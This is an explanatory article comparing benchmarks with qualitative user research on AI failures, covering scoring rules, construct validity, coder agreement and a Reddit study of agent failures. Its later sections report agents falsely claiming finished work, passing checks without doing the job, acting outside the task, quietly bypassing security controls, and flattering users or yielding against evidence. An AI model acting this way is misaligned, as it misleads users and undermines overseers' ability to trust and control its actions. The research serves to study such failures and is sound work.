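# What qualitative user research finds about AI failures that benchmarks miss

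## What benchmarks and user research each count as a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Developers announce new models with benchmark scores, and buyers often use these scores to choose between models. User research is the study of how people use a system and what goes wrong for them. For AI systems, its main methods are interviews, diary studies and analysis of text that people wrote for other purposes, such as forum posts.

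Benchmarks and user research do not find the same failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who hand whole tasks to AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf), argues that an agent can pass its developers' tests and still fail the person who gave it the work. NIST, the US standards agency, drafted guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and conceded in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Which failures each method finds, and how far each finding can be trusted, depends on what "failure" means. Here it means an outcome that falls short of someone's standard, whether that person is the user, whoever wrote the test, or an expert who checks the record afterwards.

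### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

Raji and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which together represent some task or ability. Researchers often quote this definition, as in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). The metric usually reduces performance to a single number, and the test runs without direct human intervention (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

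In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each prompt comes with a reference answer or a short list of conditions. Every model answers each prompt six times, and a separate AI model grades each answer yes or no against the reference. The ordinary score is the share of yeses, averaged over all prompts. The five best of 18 models score 96% to 98%.

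Much depends on the scoring rule. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also compute how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each. By that rule, the same five models average 85.8%. The answers are the same, but a single mistake in sixteen now counts as a failure.

Long answers need a different kind of grading because no single reference answer fits them. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that search the web and write reports. Its 203 tasks have 4,014 pass/fail criteria, about twenty per task, each weighted from 0 to 1 by importance. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria for that task, so a report can fail in part. For example, if a task had criteria weighted 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, a report that met only the first and third would score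 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%. The best agent in the study averaged 63.4% across the tasks.

Before writing the tasks, Wang and colleagues used a language model to discard requests with unclear intent or too little context. This makes sense because nobody can write criteria for a request they don't understand, but it also removes the cases in which a system would have had to work out what the person wanted.

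The test author's standard can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. Graders can also make mistakes. In *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build small browser games, a human and an automatic judge checked the same 241 requirements. The human found 75.9% of them satisfied, while the automatic judge found 46.9%. Only one person checked each game, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two was right. The problem looks much smaller for short answers. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model re-examine the answers that their grader had rejected, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

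### How the user methods collect evidence

In an interview, a researcher talks with one person, usually from a short list of open questions, and follows up on whatever seems worth pursuing. The transcript is the evidence. An interviewer can ask what the person was trying to do and why the result was no good, which graders don't do. But interviews rely on memory. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users often left out whole kinds of failure when asked to recall failures without help, and that concrete scenarios helped them remember.

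A diary study avoids some of this by having participants record events when they happen, or soon after, over days or weeks. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) reports a study very close to this design. For two weeks, 26 college students used ChatGPT as they normally would and filled in a short form about conversations that seemed worth reflecting on. They described each conversation and its purpose, noted how it went, linked to it and rated it from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.19, but by the students' own accounts 45 of the 194 usable conversations (23.1%) fell short of what they wanted. The most common problem was a misread request, which is the kind of case a benchmark excludes when it filters out prompts with unclear intent. The students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1% is not the failure rate for all their ChatGPT use.

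Content analysis uses text that already exists. Mittal and colleagues drew on 163,487 Reddit posts about using AI agents. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, began with 5.7 million Reddit posts and kept about 575,000 that concerned harm from AI. Because researchers didn't ask these users any questions, they didn't steer what the users wrote. But they also can't ask follow-up questions, and the posts leave out problems that users never noticed.

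### One letter, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. A tenant's heating has broken down, and she asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord. Under her lease, the landlord doesn't have to act until he receives a written notice that names a date for the repair, but she doesn't know this. The chatbot writes a polite, well-organised complaint that describes the cold flat and asks for help soon, without naming a date. She likes the letter and sends it.

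A benchmark that included the same request might check that the letter is addressed to the landlord, describes the fault, has a polite tone, and uses sound grammar. The letter would pass on every count, and the tenant would give it five out of five. But a housing adviser who compares the letter with the lease would call it a failure, because it does not oblige the landlord to do anything.

These verdicts can change even when the letter stays the same. If the test author had known about the lease and included the notice in the criteria, the letter would have failed the benchmark. If the tenant spends three weeks in the cold and a neighbour explains the rule, she changes her mind. The expert's verdict isn't automatically final either, because the tenant may have wanted above all to stay on good terms with her landlord, and the adviser couldn't have known that from the documents alone.

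Researchers have to choose among these standards, and their choice affects their results. Ojewale and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating signalled an unmet goal. Under that rule, the tenant's letter would be recorded as "none observed". Mittal and colleagues also judged failure from the user's perspective, but they counted cases where an agent exceeded its instructions or falsely reported a task as finished, and left out cases where it merely could not solve a coding problem. A wrong answer alone does not count as a failure in their study, though it does in nearly every benchmark and did for the students.

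### Which failures exist, how common they are, how bad they are

Discovery means finding that a type of failure exists, and one well-documented case is enough. Prevalence is the share of uses or users in which a failure occurs, so measuring it requires counting both the failures and everything that could have failed. The two shares can differ widely. If 100 people each have 50 conversations, and 30 of those people encounter a failure once, the failure has affected 30% of users and 0.6% of uses.

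Severity is how bad the consequences are. It can't be inferred from prevalence, and setting priorities sensibly requires both. The glossary to a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Severity also depends on who judges it. Rowe and colleagues recorded how serious each poster seemed to consider the harm, as high, moderate or low. By the user's own standard, the tenant would have seen no harm on the day she sent the letter.

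Mittal and colleagues found at least one failure described in 4,367 of their 163,487 posts, or 2.7%, but this is not a failure rate for AI agents. People post about what annoys or surprises them, many posts describe no task at all, and the study's automatic classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. The researchers used Reddit to find types of failure, then asked a separate group of 73 experienced users how often they had met each type and how serious it was.

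Benchmark error rates can be misread in the same way. Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate prompt only if at least one model in their trial group got it wrong at least once. This makes the test informative, but the resulting error rate is a poor estimate of the share of ordinary requests that go wrong. They decided what to test by first collecting widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, so the benchmark measured how models did on kinds of tasks where users had already found failures.

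### Coding, codebooks and agreement between coders

Interview transcripts, diary entries and posts have no scores, so researchers turn them into findings by coding, which means labelling passages with categories. The list of categories is called the codebook, and a good one defines them precisely enough for a second person to apply. Ojewale and colleagues define "misinterpretation and reframing" as the model answering a different question from the one intended, or framing it unhelpfully, so that the user has to restate or redirect. A separate category covers conversations that never reach a usable result despite repeated attempts. Many real conversations could plausibly fit either category.

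Researchers can draw failure categories from the text they study or fix them in advance. Mittal and colleagues first agreed on what would count as a failure, then read posts from eight Reddit communities until they had 15 failures from each, and drafted a codebook from those 120 posts. They then used a language model to search larger samples for anything the draft had missed, and a researcher reviewed each suggestion. This added six categories, for a total of 23, and the search stopped at saturation, when further data yielded no new categories. Rowe and colleagues used both methods. They labelled every post for six preset features, such as who suffered the harm, but built their list of harm types from the posts alone.

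Whichever way the codebook comes about, two people using it will sometimes disagree. The simplest check is the share of items on which they give the same label, but that share can be high by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two coders would match if each assigned labels at their usual rate without reading the text. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. In the invented example below, two coders decide whether each of 100 posts describes a misread request. The category is common in the first set of posts and rare in the second.

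| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Both say no | 46 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

The coders agree on 92 posts in both sets. In the second set, each coder says yes to only 6 posts in 100, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. On nearly all the posts where they agree, both said no. The posts that matter for a study of failures are the ten that at least one coder flagged, and the coders agree on two of those.

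*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared failure labels across OpenAI and Anthropic and found 95.1% agreement but a kappa of 0.29, because about 96% of the labels fell into one category. The human and the automatic judge in *OCTAVE* had a similar kappa, about 0.26, but agreed on only 61.8% of requirements. Readers therefore need the raw agreement and the category counts to interpret kappa. According to the calculations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the distortion from uneven categories becomes evident once one category covers more than about 60% of items. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a case in which observed agreement is high but kappa is below zero.

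Percentage agreement alone is no safer. Ojewale and colleagues used this measure, and 149 of their 194 conversations were labelled "none observed". Two coders assigning labels at random, at the rates in the final results, would have agreed about 60% of the time. Mittal and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.71 between two human coders, which counts as "substantial" by a common convention that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, based on little more than their own judgement.

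Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the coders apply the codebook in the same way. Agreement cannot establish construct validity, which is whether a category captures the quality it is named after. For example, two coders who followed the students' rule would both put the tenant's letter under "none observed", but the housing adviser would still call it a failure.

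## What a benchmark score and a user's account can each establish

A benchmark score alone establishes only that a model gave answers that the scoring rule accepted on a particular set of tasks. We can infer from the score that the model reasons well, or would be useful in a clinic, only as far as the test has construct validity. Similarly, an interview transcript is good evidence that a person described a failure in certain words, but weaker evidence that the failure happened as described or that other users would recognise it. Psychologists and qualitative researchers developed standards for drawing inferences from test scores and interviews long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

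### The parts of construct validity

Construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into several parts.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover every important aspect of the quality it is meant to measure. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, according to an article republished by the University of Sydney (2026), so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the score about writing or customer service. This focus suits a test of expert knowledge, but it makes the score a poor ranking of general usefulness. Gaps in coverage can also be much narrower. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students that bans calculators and therefore uses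 numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from its questions leaves out awkward numbers.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results outside the test. A researcher working on medical benchmarks told Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*More than Marketing?*, 2024) that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to clinical settings. A score can also fail to predict results on very similar questions. When researchers gave models new problems like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the models did markedly worse than on GSM8K itself. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test questions.

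A benchmark's ecological validity is how closely it resembles real use. One benchmark tests whether models understand what other people know and believe by having them read invented group conversations and answer questions about the participants. In real use, someone who wants help with a message to an offended colleague tells the chatbot only one side of the story and doesn't ask a question that has a correct answer.

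An artificial benchmark might predict real performance well even if it doesn't resemble real use, just as an eye chart looks nothing like a road but still identifies people who can't read the signs. Researchers have to check whether it does, and ChatBench is one such check. It compares models answering alone with people answering with a model's help.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new language-model benchmarks. After keyword and automatic screening, 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the evidence for the authors' claims.

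Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in ordinary language. For convenience, 12.3% drew all their questions from existing datasets, and another 27.0% drew some of them that way. Only 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which readers need to judge whether a one-point lead could be due to chance.

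Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These figures describe what authors reported, which can differ from how good their tests were. A benchmark may predict well even if its authors never defend it, and justifying a bad test doesn't make it valid. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

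Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement was well above chance but far from complete. Their average kappa was 0.524, using a variant that corrects for chance differently from Cohen's. Differences of a few points between the review's percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the broad finding that most benchmarks rest on a thin argument for validity doesn't depend on them.

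### Evaluation as social-science measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, trace these weaknesses to a missing step. They argue that reasoning and stereotyping, like democracy and ideology, are abstract, disputed and impossible to observe directly. Social scientists have measured such concepts for more than fifty years, and Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels.

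Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The first level is everything people might mean by that phrase. The second is an explicit definition tied to things evaluators can observe. For example, they might choose three groups, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The third level is the instrument, here the instructions for annotators and a rule for adding up their counts. The last level is the measurements.

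Errors can enter at any of these levels, and checks at one may not catch errors at another. For example, a person with a disability might point out that the annotators' list omits a familiar kind of condescension, calling disabled people "inspirational". Annotators who follow the list will all miss it, and their agreement may still be high.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Benchmarks for mathematical reasoning have a different problem, which measurement researchers call a failure of discriminant validity. Some of their scores correlate with how often particular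 numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

A project at the City of Amsterdam shows how user research can supply the missing second level. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) asked an advisory board of city staff to rate ten values for choosing a language model. Honesty was not on the list, but in discussion board members said they could accept a model that failed to answer if it was open about its limits. The team therefore measured honesty separately from factual accuracy, and found across more than 30 models that a high score on one did not imply a high score on the other.

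The choice of people to consult also affects what a benchmark would measure. When the team put similar questions to users of the city's internal chatbot, the 429 who replied ranked quality and factual accuracy far above everything else. They gave inclusion and sustainability much lower scores than the board had.

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that existing evaluations work well enough. They reply that AI systems are now used in many more settings and that the limits of current tests are widely understood. This shows that there is a problem, but it is weaker evidence for their framework, because they argue from examples and do not test whether evaluations built on it predict real outcomes better than ordinary ones. Their most useful point for readers of benchmark scores is probably that validity belongs to a particular use of a test, so evidence from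 one setting doesn't automatically carry over to another.

### What practitioners do with the scores

Three interview studies asked people who choose or build AI systems how they use benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy in September 2024. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of the City of Amsterdam.

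Hardy and colleagues found that everyone they interviewed used scores to compare models, but how much the comparison mattered depended on their job. Academic researchers treated a higher score as progress in itself, and one interviewee said that papers that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. In product and policy work, a poor score could rule out a model, but a good score was seldom enough to launch it. One engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people.

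Interviewees were happiest with benchmarks that measured nearly what they wanted from the product. Developers of speech recognition, for instance, trusted the word error rate because the system's purpose is to get the words right. Few products have such a convenient measure. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees consulted public leaderboards to narrow their options, but none reported running a broad benchmark suite to evaluate a finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

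They relied instead on informal trials and on the judgment of experts and users, which sometimes surprised them. One interviewee, who worked on a voice interface for cars, described sessions in which people thought aloud while using a system. The model would do something only roughly related to the request, and the user would be delighted by what the technical staff considered a bug. User feedback was also limited, since a thumbs-down doesn't identify what went wrong. Even teams with plenty of evaluation data often couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search component or the model, so they didn't know what to fix.

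In Amsterdam, even technical staff were unfamiliar with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test that developers often cite, and struggled to say what a given score would mean for their work. They also said that if they saw raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the top model and overlook one that was just as good in practice and better on other values. The city's public overview therefore translates scores for factual accuracy and honesty into ratings from 1 to 5. These ratings are easier to read, but any flaws in the benchmark still affect them.

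These studies are good evidence of why practitioners distrust benchmarks but poor evidence of how many do, because the samples are small and none was random. Hardy and colleagues deliberately included people who had decided against using benchmarks, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. Interviews also cannot show that a benchmark fails to predict performance. That would require comparing scores with results in use, and all three studies relied on what people reported about their own work.

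### Humanity's First Exam as a partial answer

One of the practitioners' worries was that a good score can hide failures that matter. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam around a version of this problem. They distinguish what a model can do at least once (its ceiling) from what it does every time (its floor).

The five best models all score 100% when one success in four tries earns credit (the ceiling). When all sixteen answers to a family of questions must be right (the floor), they score from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Their single-try scores are 96% to 98%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

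If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its mistakes fell at random, its chance of answering sixteen in a row correctly would be 0.97 to the power of 16, or about 61%. The real average is 85.8%, so the mistakes must cluster. These models have particular weak spots and rarely make mistakes on most families of questions.

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps much less with these than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the test's 544 prompts (58%) include an image.

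The design addresses several criticisms in Bean and colleagues' review. It tests close variants of each question, reports confidence intervals, and keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. People can submit additional everyday questions that current models get wrong through a public competition open until December 15, 2026.

Coverage remains the weak point. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions where a failure would be easy to explain and look absurd, a criterion they call "shock value". That is a reasonable way to find embarrassing mistakes, but it excludes less obvious ones, such as the missing date in the tenant's letter, which otherwise read well. Each prompt is also a single exchange with a checkable answer, so the test can't show what happens when a request is vague or a conversation goes on for an hour.

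Rojas also concludes that an agent built on a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time could still fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates compound. At 97% accuracy per step, it would complete a 23-step task about half the time. But this again assumes that mistakes occur at random, and the exam's results suggest they don't. The success rate could be far higher for an agent whose work avoids the model's weak spots, or far lower for one that has to count objects in every picture.

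### Standards for users' accounts

Qualitative researchers most often judge their work by the four criteria of trustworthiness that Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba set out in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). The guide *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research* calls quantitative criteria such as reliability and objectivity unsuitable for qualitative studies. Other sources treat the two sets of criteria as parallel. *Editors' perspectives on the peer-review process in biomedical journals*, for example, pairs the first three criteria with quantitative counterparts. The usual counterpart of the fourth is objectivity.

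| Criterion | What a study has to show | Nearest quantitative idea | Common procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | The findings are true to what participants experienced | Validity | Triangulation, checking findings with participants |
| Transferability | Readers can judge whether the findings apply elsewhere | External validity | Detailed description of the people and the setting |
| Dependability | The research process was consistent and others can follow it | Reliability | A record of decisions, an outside audit |
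| Confirmability | The conclusions come from the data | Objectivity | Quotations, notes on the researcher's own assumptions |

Transferability depends more on the reader's judgement than statistical generalisation does. The 26 people Ojewale and colleagues studied cannot represent all ChatGPT users, but a reader who knows that they were college students, and what they used ChatGPT for, can make a sensible guess about which of their problems a trainee accountant would share.

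Triangulation means checking a finding against more than one source, method or researcher. *The role of duty, gender and intergenerational care in grandmothers' parenting* used field notes alongside interviews, and team members compared their separate analyses. Agreement between sources is the strongest evidence when the sources are prone to different errors. Interviews and Reddit posts about AI can corroborate each other about a failure that annoys users, but both miss failures that users never noticed, so a problem's absence from both is not evidence that it is rare.

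Checking findings with participants, often called member checking, guards against misunderstanding them. A looser version consults other people with similar experience. For *Risk factors for manifestations of frailty in hospitalized older adults*, researchers presented their findings to five members of a local older people's group, who said the points about ward culture and staff shortages matched their experience. This is some evidence that the findings apply beyond the sample, though five people is very few.

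Neither version corrects participants' own mistakes. If a researcher reported that the tenant was satisfied with her letter, the tenant would confirm it, and the finding would be credible in Lincoln and Guba's sense. But it would not show whether the letter obliged her landlord to act. This is a serious limit for studies of AI failures, and the remedy is to have an expert examine the output as well.

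A careful analyst also looks for cases that don't fit. *Empathy in Workplace Relationships*, an interview study of young nurses, lists attention to "disconfirming accounts" among its safeguards. A researcher studying AI failures would ask about times when the same kind of request went well. However, the four criteria set no minimum standard, and authors can list every recommended procedure and still produce a shallow analysis.

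### The dispute over coder agreement

Dependability looks like the place where a measure such as Cohen's kappa belongs, but qualitative researchers disagree about whether it does.

Content analysts, who code texts to count and compare them, regard agreement between coders as essential. Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook *Content Analysis* is a standard reference, argues that data are of little use if others following the same instructions could not reproduce them. If one coder finds misread requests in 40 posts and another finds them in 70, the result depends on who did the reading. On this view, a count has no clear meaning without agreement, though agreement doesn't prove that the category is good.

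The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject agreement between coders as a standard for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis. They argue that researchers develop themes by interpreting a transcript rather than finding them already there. Each researcher's interpretation draws on knowledge and experience that another may not share, so two people could reach different readings of the same interviews that are both well supported. High agreement may show only that the coders had learned to code alike. Pursuing it can also push a study towards shallow categories, because those are the easiest to apply consistently. Braun and Clarke would rather judge an analysis by its depth, its coherence and how openly the researcher reflects on their own part in it.

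Content analysts fairly reply that readers need some way to tell an insight from a researcher's idiosyncratic reading. Quotations and a record of decisions help, but the researcher chooses the quotations. Supporters of Braun and Clarke can answer that a second coder trained by the first is hardly an independent check.

Many studies of AI fall between the two positions. Van der Maden and colleagues cite Braun and Clarke's method, yet two of them coded three interviews separately, compared the results and developed a shared codebook, which went through four versions. While discussing their differences, they found that the boundary between "context-specificity" and "domain-specificity" was unclear. Hardy and colleagues also resolved disagreements by discussion. Discussion is a good way to improve definitions, but readers can't tell from it how much the coders disagreed at the start or whether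 the more senior one usually prevailed.

Much of the dispute over kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, goes away once it is clear what a study claims. For discovery, a kappa adds little to a convincing reading of a single case. It matters more for a frequency, because another coder might have produced a different number. The same paper can make both kinds of claim. Van der Maden and colleagues' central idea, that teams collect evaluation data they cannot act on, depends on the interviews they quote. But they also report that 12 of their 19 interviewees relied on informal "vibe checks", and the content analysts' demand for a kappa is reasonable for that figure.

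## Content analysis of public posts about AI failures

People annoyed with an AI system often complain about it online, and a language model can sort millions of these complaints cheaply. Rowe and colleagues spent about $3,500 on computing to process 5.7 million posts. But researchers using this method don't choose who posts and can't check what happened, and they read only a tiny fraction of the posts themselves.

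Rowe and colleagues' study of harm from AI and Mittal and colleagues' study of AI agents both date from October 2026 and draw on Reddit, a discussion site divided by topic into communities called subreddits.

### From Reddit posts to 23 types of failure

Mittal and colleagues collected posts from 82,951 users of eight subreddits between January 2025 and June 2026. Two communities supplied 57% of the posts: r/LocalLLaMA, for people who run models on their own hardware, and r/ClaudeAI, for users of Anthropic's models. The researchers also looked for communities about using agents for research, writing or office work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and little activity. Their list therefore mainly describes what goes wrong for programmers.

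The researchers drafted a codebook from 120 posts, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to search samples of the posts for missing categories. Its instructions allowed a new category only where no existing one was a reasonable fit. The largest sample held 10% of the posts, so the search could have missed rare types of failure that appear only in the other 90%.

The researchers named the finished list MANDATE, after the initials of its seven groups. They then had GPT-5.1 classify all the posts. For each failure it found, the model copied the relevant words, chose one of the 23 categories and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted only labels that scored at least 0.7.

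To check the results, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the classifier's answers, then resolved their disagreements. Of the classifier's labels, 95% were correct (its precision), and it found 66% of the real failures (its recall).

The recall figure is probably too high. The classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts, and only the other 25 were a random sample. Since it found failures in 2.7% of all posts, fewer than one of those 25 would be expected to contain a failure. The check therefore mainly tested how well the classifier sorted failures in posts it had flagged, and gave little evidence about how many failures it had missed.

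### What agent users complain about

The classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, because about a third of these posts described more than one type.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Commonest type in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting work the agent never did (10.3%) |
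| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The only type in its group |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The only type in its group |

The most common complaint was that agents kept running without making progress, which Mittal and colleagues call "unbounded or idle execution". In a scenario they based on such posts, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app and goes for coffee. Twenty minutes later, the agent is still "thinking" and has changed nothing. It continues until it has used up the user's daily allowance.

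Many of these failures would not show up in a benchmark score. If an agent fixes a bug but also rewrites six files the user told it to leave alone, it can still pass every test of the fix. Idle execution, by contrast, does happen in test runs. *Pairing Matters* (2026) examined 1,100 failed runs by coding agents and found that loops without progress and exhausted budgets made up the largest group (35.1%), just ahead of wrong or incomplete fixes (32.9%). The logs recorded the difference, but a pass rate counts both as failed runs.

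*Wink* (2026), a review of coding sessions that users had marked as disliked, also describes infinite loops and changes nobody asked for. Reddit posts, test logs and disliked sessions are prone to different errors, so together they leave little doubt that agents get stuck in loops. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of reports to 20.7%, while the share of termination and resource failures rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks with more room for waste. That is plausible, but the shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one raises the combined share of the rest even if the number of other failures stays the same. The researchers also did not know how many tasks people gave to agents, so they could not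 tell whether either type of failure became more or less common per task.

### What users remember and what they have experienced

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 agent users in July and August 2026, first asking them to describe an occasion when an agent had let them down. Each participant then read a scenario of about 150 words for each of five of the 23 types and reported whether they had experienced that type. Each type had between 14 and 17 raters.

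Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure at the start, and together they named 14 types. But after participants read the scenarios, at least one rater for every type said they had experienced it. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. Mittal and colleagues conclude that people forget many of the failures they encounter.

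This is probably true, but the test exaggerates it. The opening question was about a single occasion, and 36 people with one story each were unlikely to cover 23 types, even with good memories. They would also tend to pick a story in which something went badly wrong, which flattery seldom involves. The scenarios may have led people to report too many experiences, since it is easy to read a vivid description and feel that the same thing has happened to you. Asking everyone who reported an experience to describe the latest one partly guarded against this.

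Participants' experience bore little relation to what people post about:

| Type of failure | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Unwarranted certainty | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
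| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 types, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.03, where 1 means identical orders, −1 means opposite orders and 0 means no relation. The types that people recalled unprompted didn't match the survey's prevalence figures either (correlation −0.06).

With only 23 types, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4. The prevalence figures are also imprecise. Eleven of 17 raters is 65%, but even if the raters had been a random sample of agent users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Random error of this kind pulls correlations towards zero. A close match between posts and experience is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

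The two columns also measure different things. The Reddit figures are counts of complaints, while the survey figures are counts of people who have experienced a failure at least once. A failure that nearly everyone experiences but few people mind would correctly rank low on Reddit and high in the survey. This is reason enough not to treat a count of posts as a ranking of problems when deciding what to fix.

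Raters could only report experiencing failures they had noticed. More of them tended to report the types of failure that they found easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46). The figure of 5 of 17 for bypassed security controls is therefore probably too low, since an agent that quietly gives itself permission to edit a protected file may do so several times before anyone finds out.

### Are the worst failures the hardest to notice?

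Participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice, both on scales from 1 to 5. They tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, which is too strong to put down to chance. This is worrying for anyone who relies on users to supervise agents.

But the survey's wording complicates this result. People who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while everyone else rated an imagined one. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from experience. These were 0.6 to 0.8 points lower on severity, and about half a point higher on noticeability than the ratings of people who only thought the failure plausible. A failure type that few people had experienced would therefore look more severe and harder to notice simply because more of its raters were imagining it.

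This can hardly explain the whole pattern, because it would shift a type's average severity by less than a point, and the averages range from 1.8 (an agent wrongly denies having a tool) to 4.2 (an agent bypasses a security control). Still, the correlation partly reflects what people fear. To find out whether severe failures actually go unnoticed more often, researchers would have to look for them in records of agents' work.

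Mittal and colleagues title their discussion "Noticeability Affects Perceived Severity", but the correlation also doesn't show that a failure seems worse because it is hidden. The correlation could instead arise because an agent working on files and permissions outside the chat can do more damage there and is harder to watch.

There are at least two possible explanations for the milder ratings from experience. Mittal and colleagues point out that experienced users already know practical remedies, such as giving clearer instructions or checking the output by hand. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix and still called the failure only slightly serious. The second explanation is that the study recruited people who use agents nearly every day, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them after a bad failure, and those people might have given much higher ratings.

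### Which failures researchers study

Mittal and colleagues also asked whether research attention follows users' experience. They first tried counting papers, but stopped because many scattered papers do not make an organised field. Instead, they had AI agents search for seven signs of an established research community, such as a survey paper, a benchmark that others reuse, or a regular workshop. The search produced 214 items, of which only 20 concerned an agent acting for a user whose expectations mattered.

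Each failure type then received a maturity score from 0 to 3. A type scored 0 if all the work on it predated language models or came from other fields, and 1 if researchers had studied it in language models but never in an agent working for a user. It scored 2 if they had studied it in such an agent, and 3 if the topic also had workshops, tutorials or conference tracks. More prevalent failure types tended to have lower maturity scores, with a correlation of −0.46. Exposure of information, which one of 14 raters had encountered, scored 3. For idle execution, which 11 of 17 had encountered, the search found only three papers on remedies, and none studied agents working for users.

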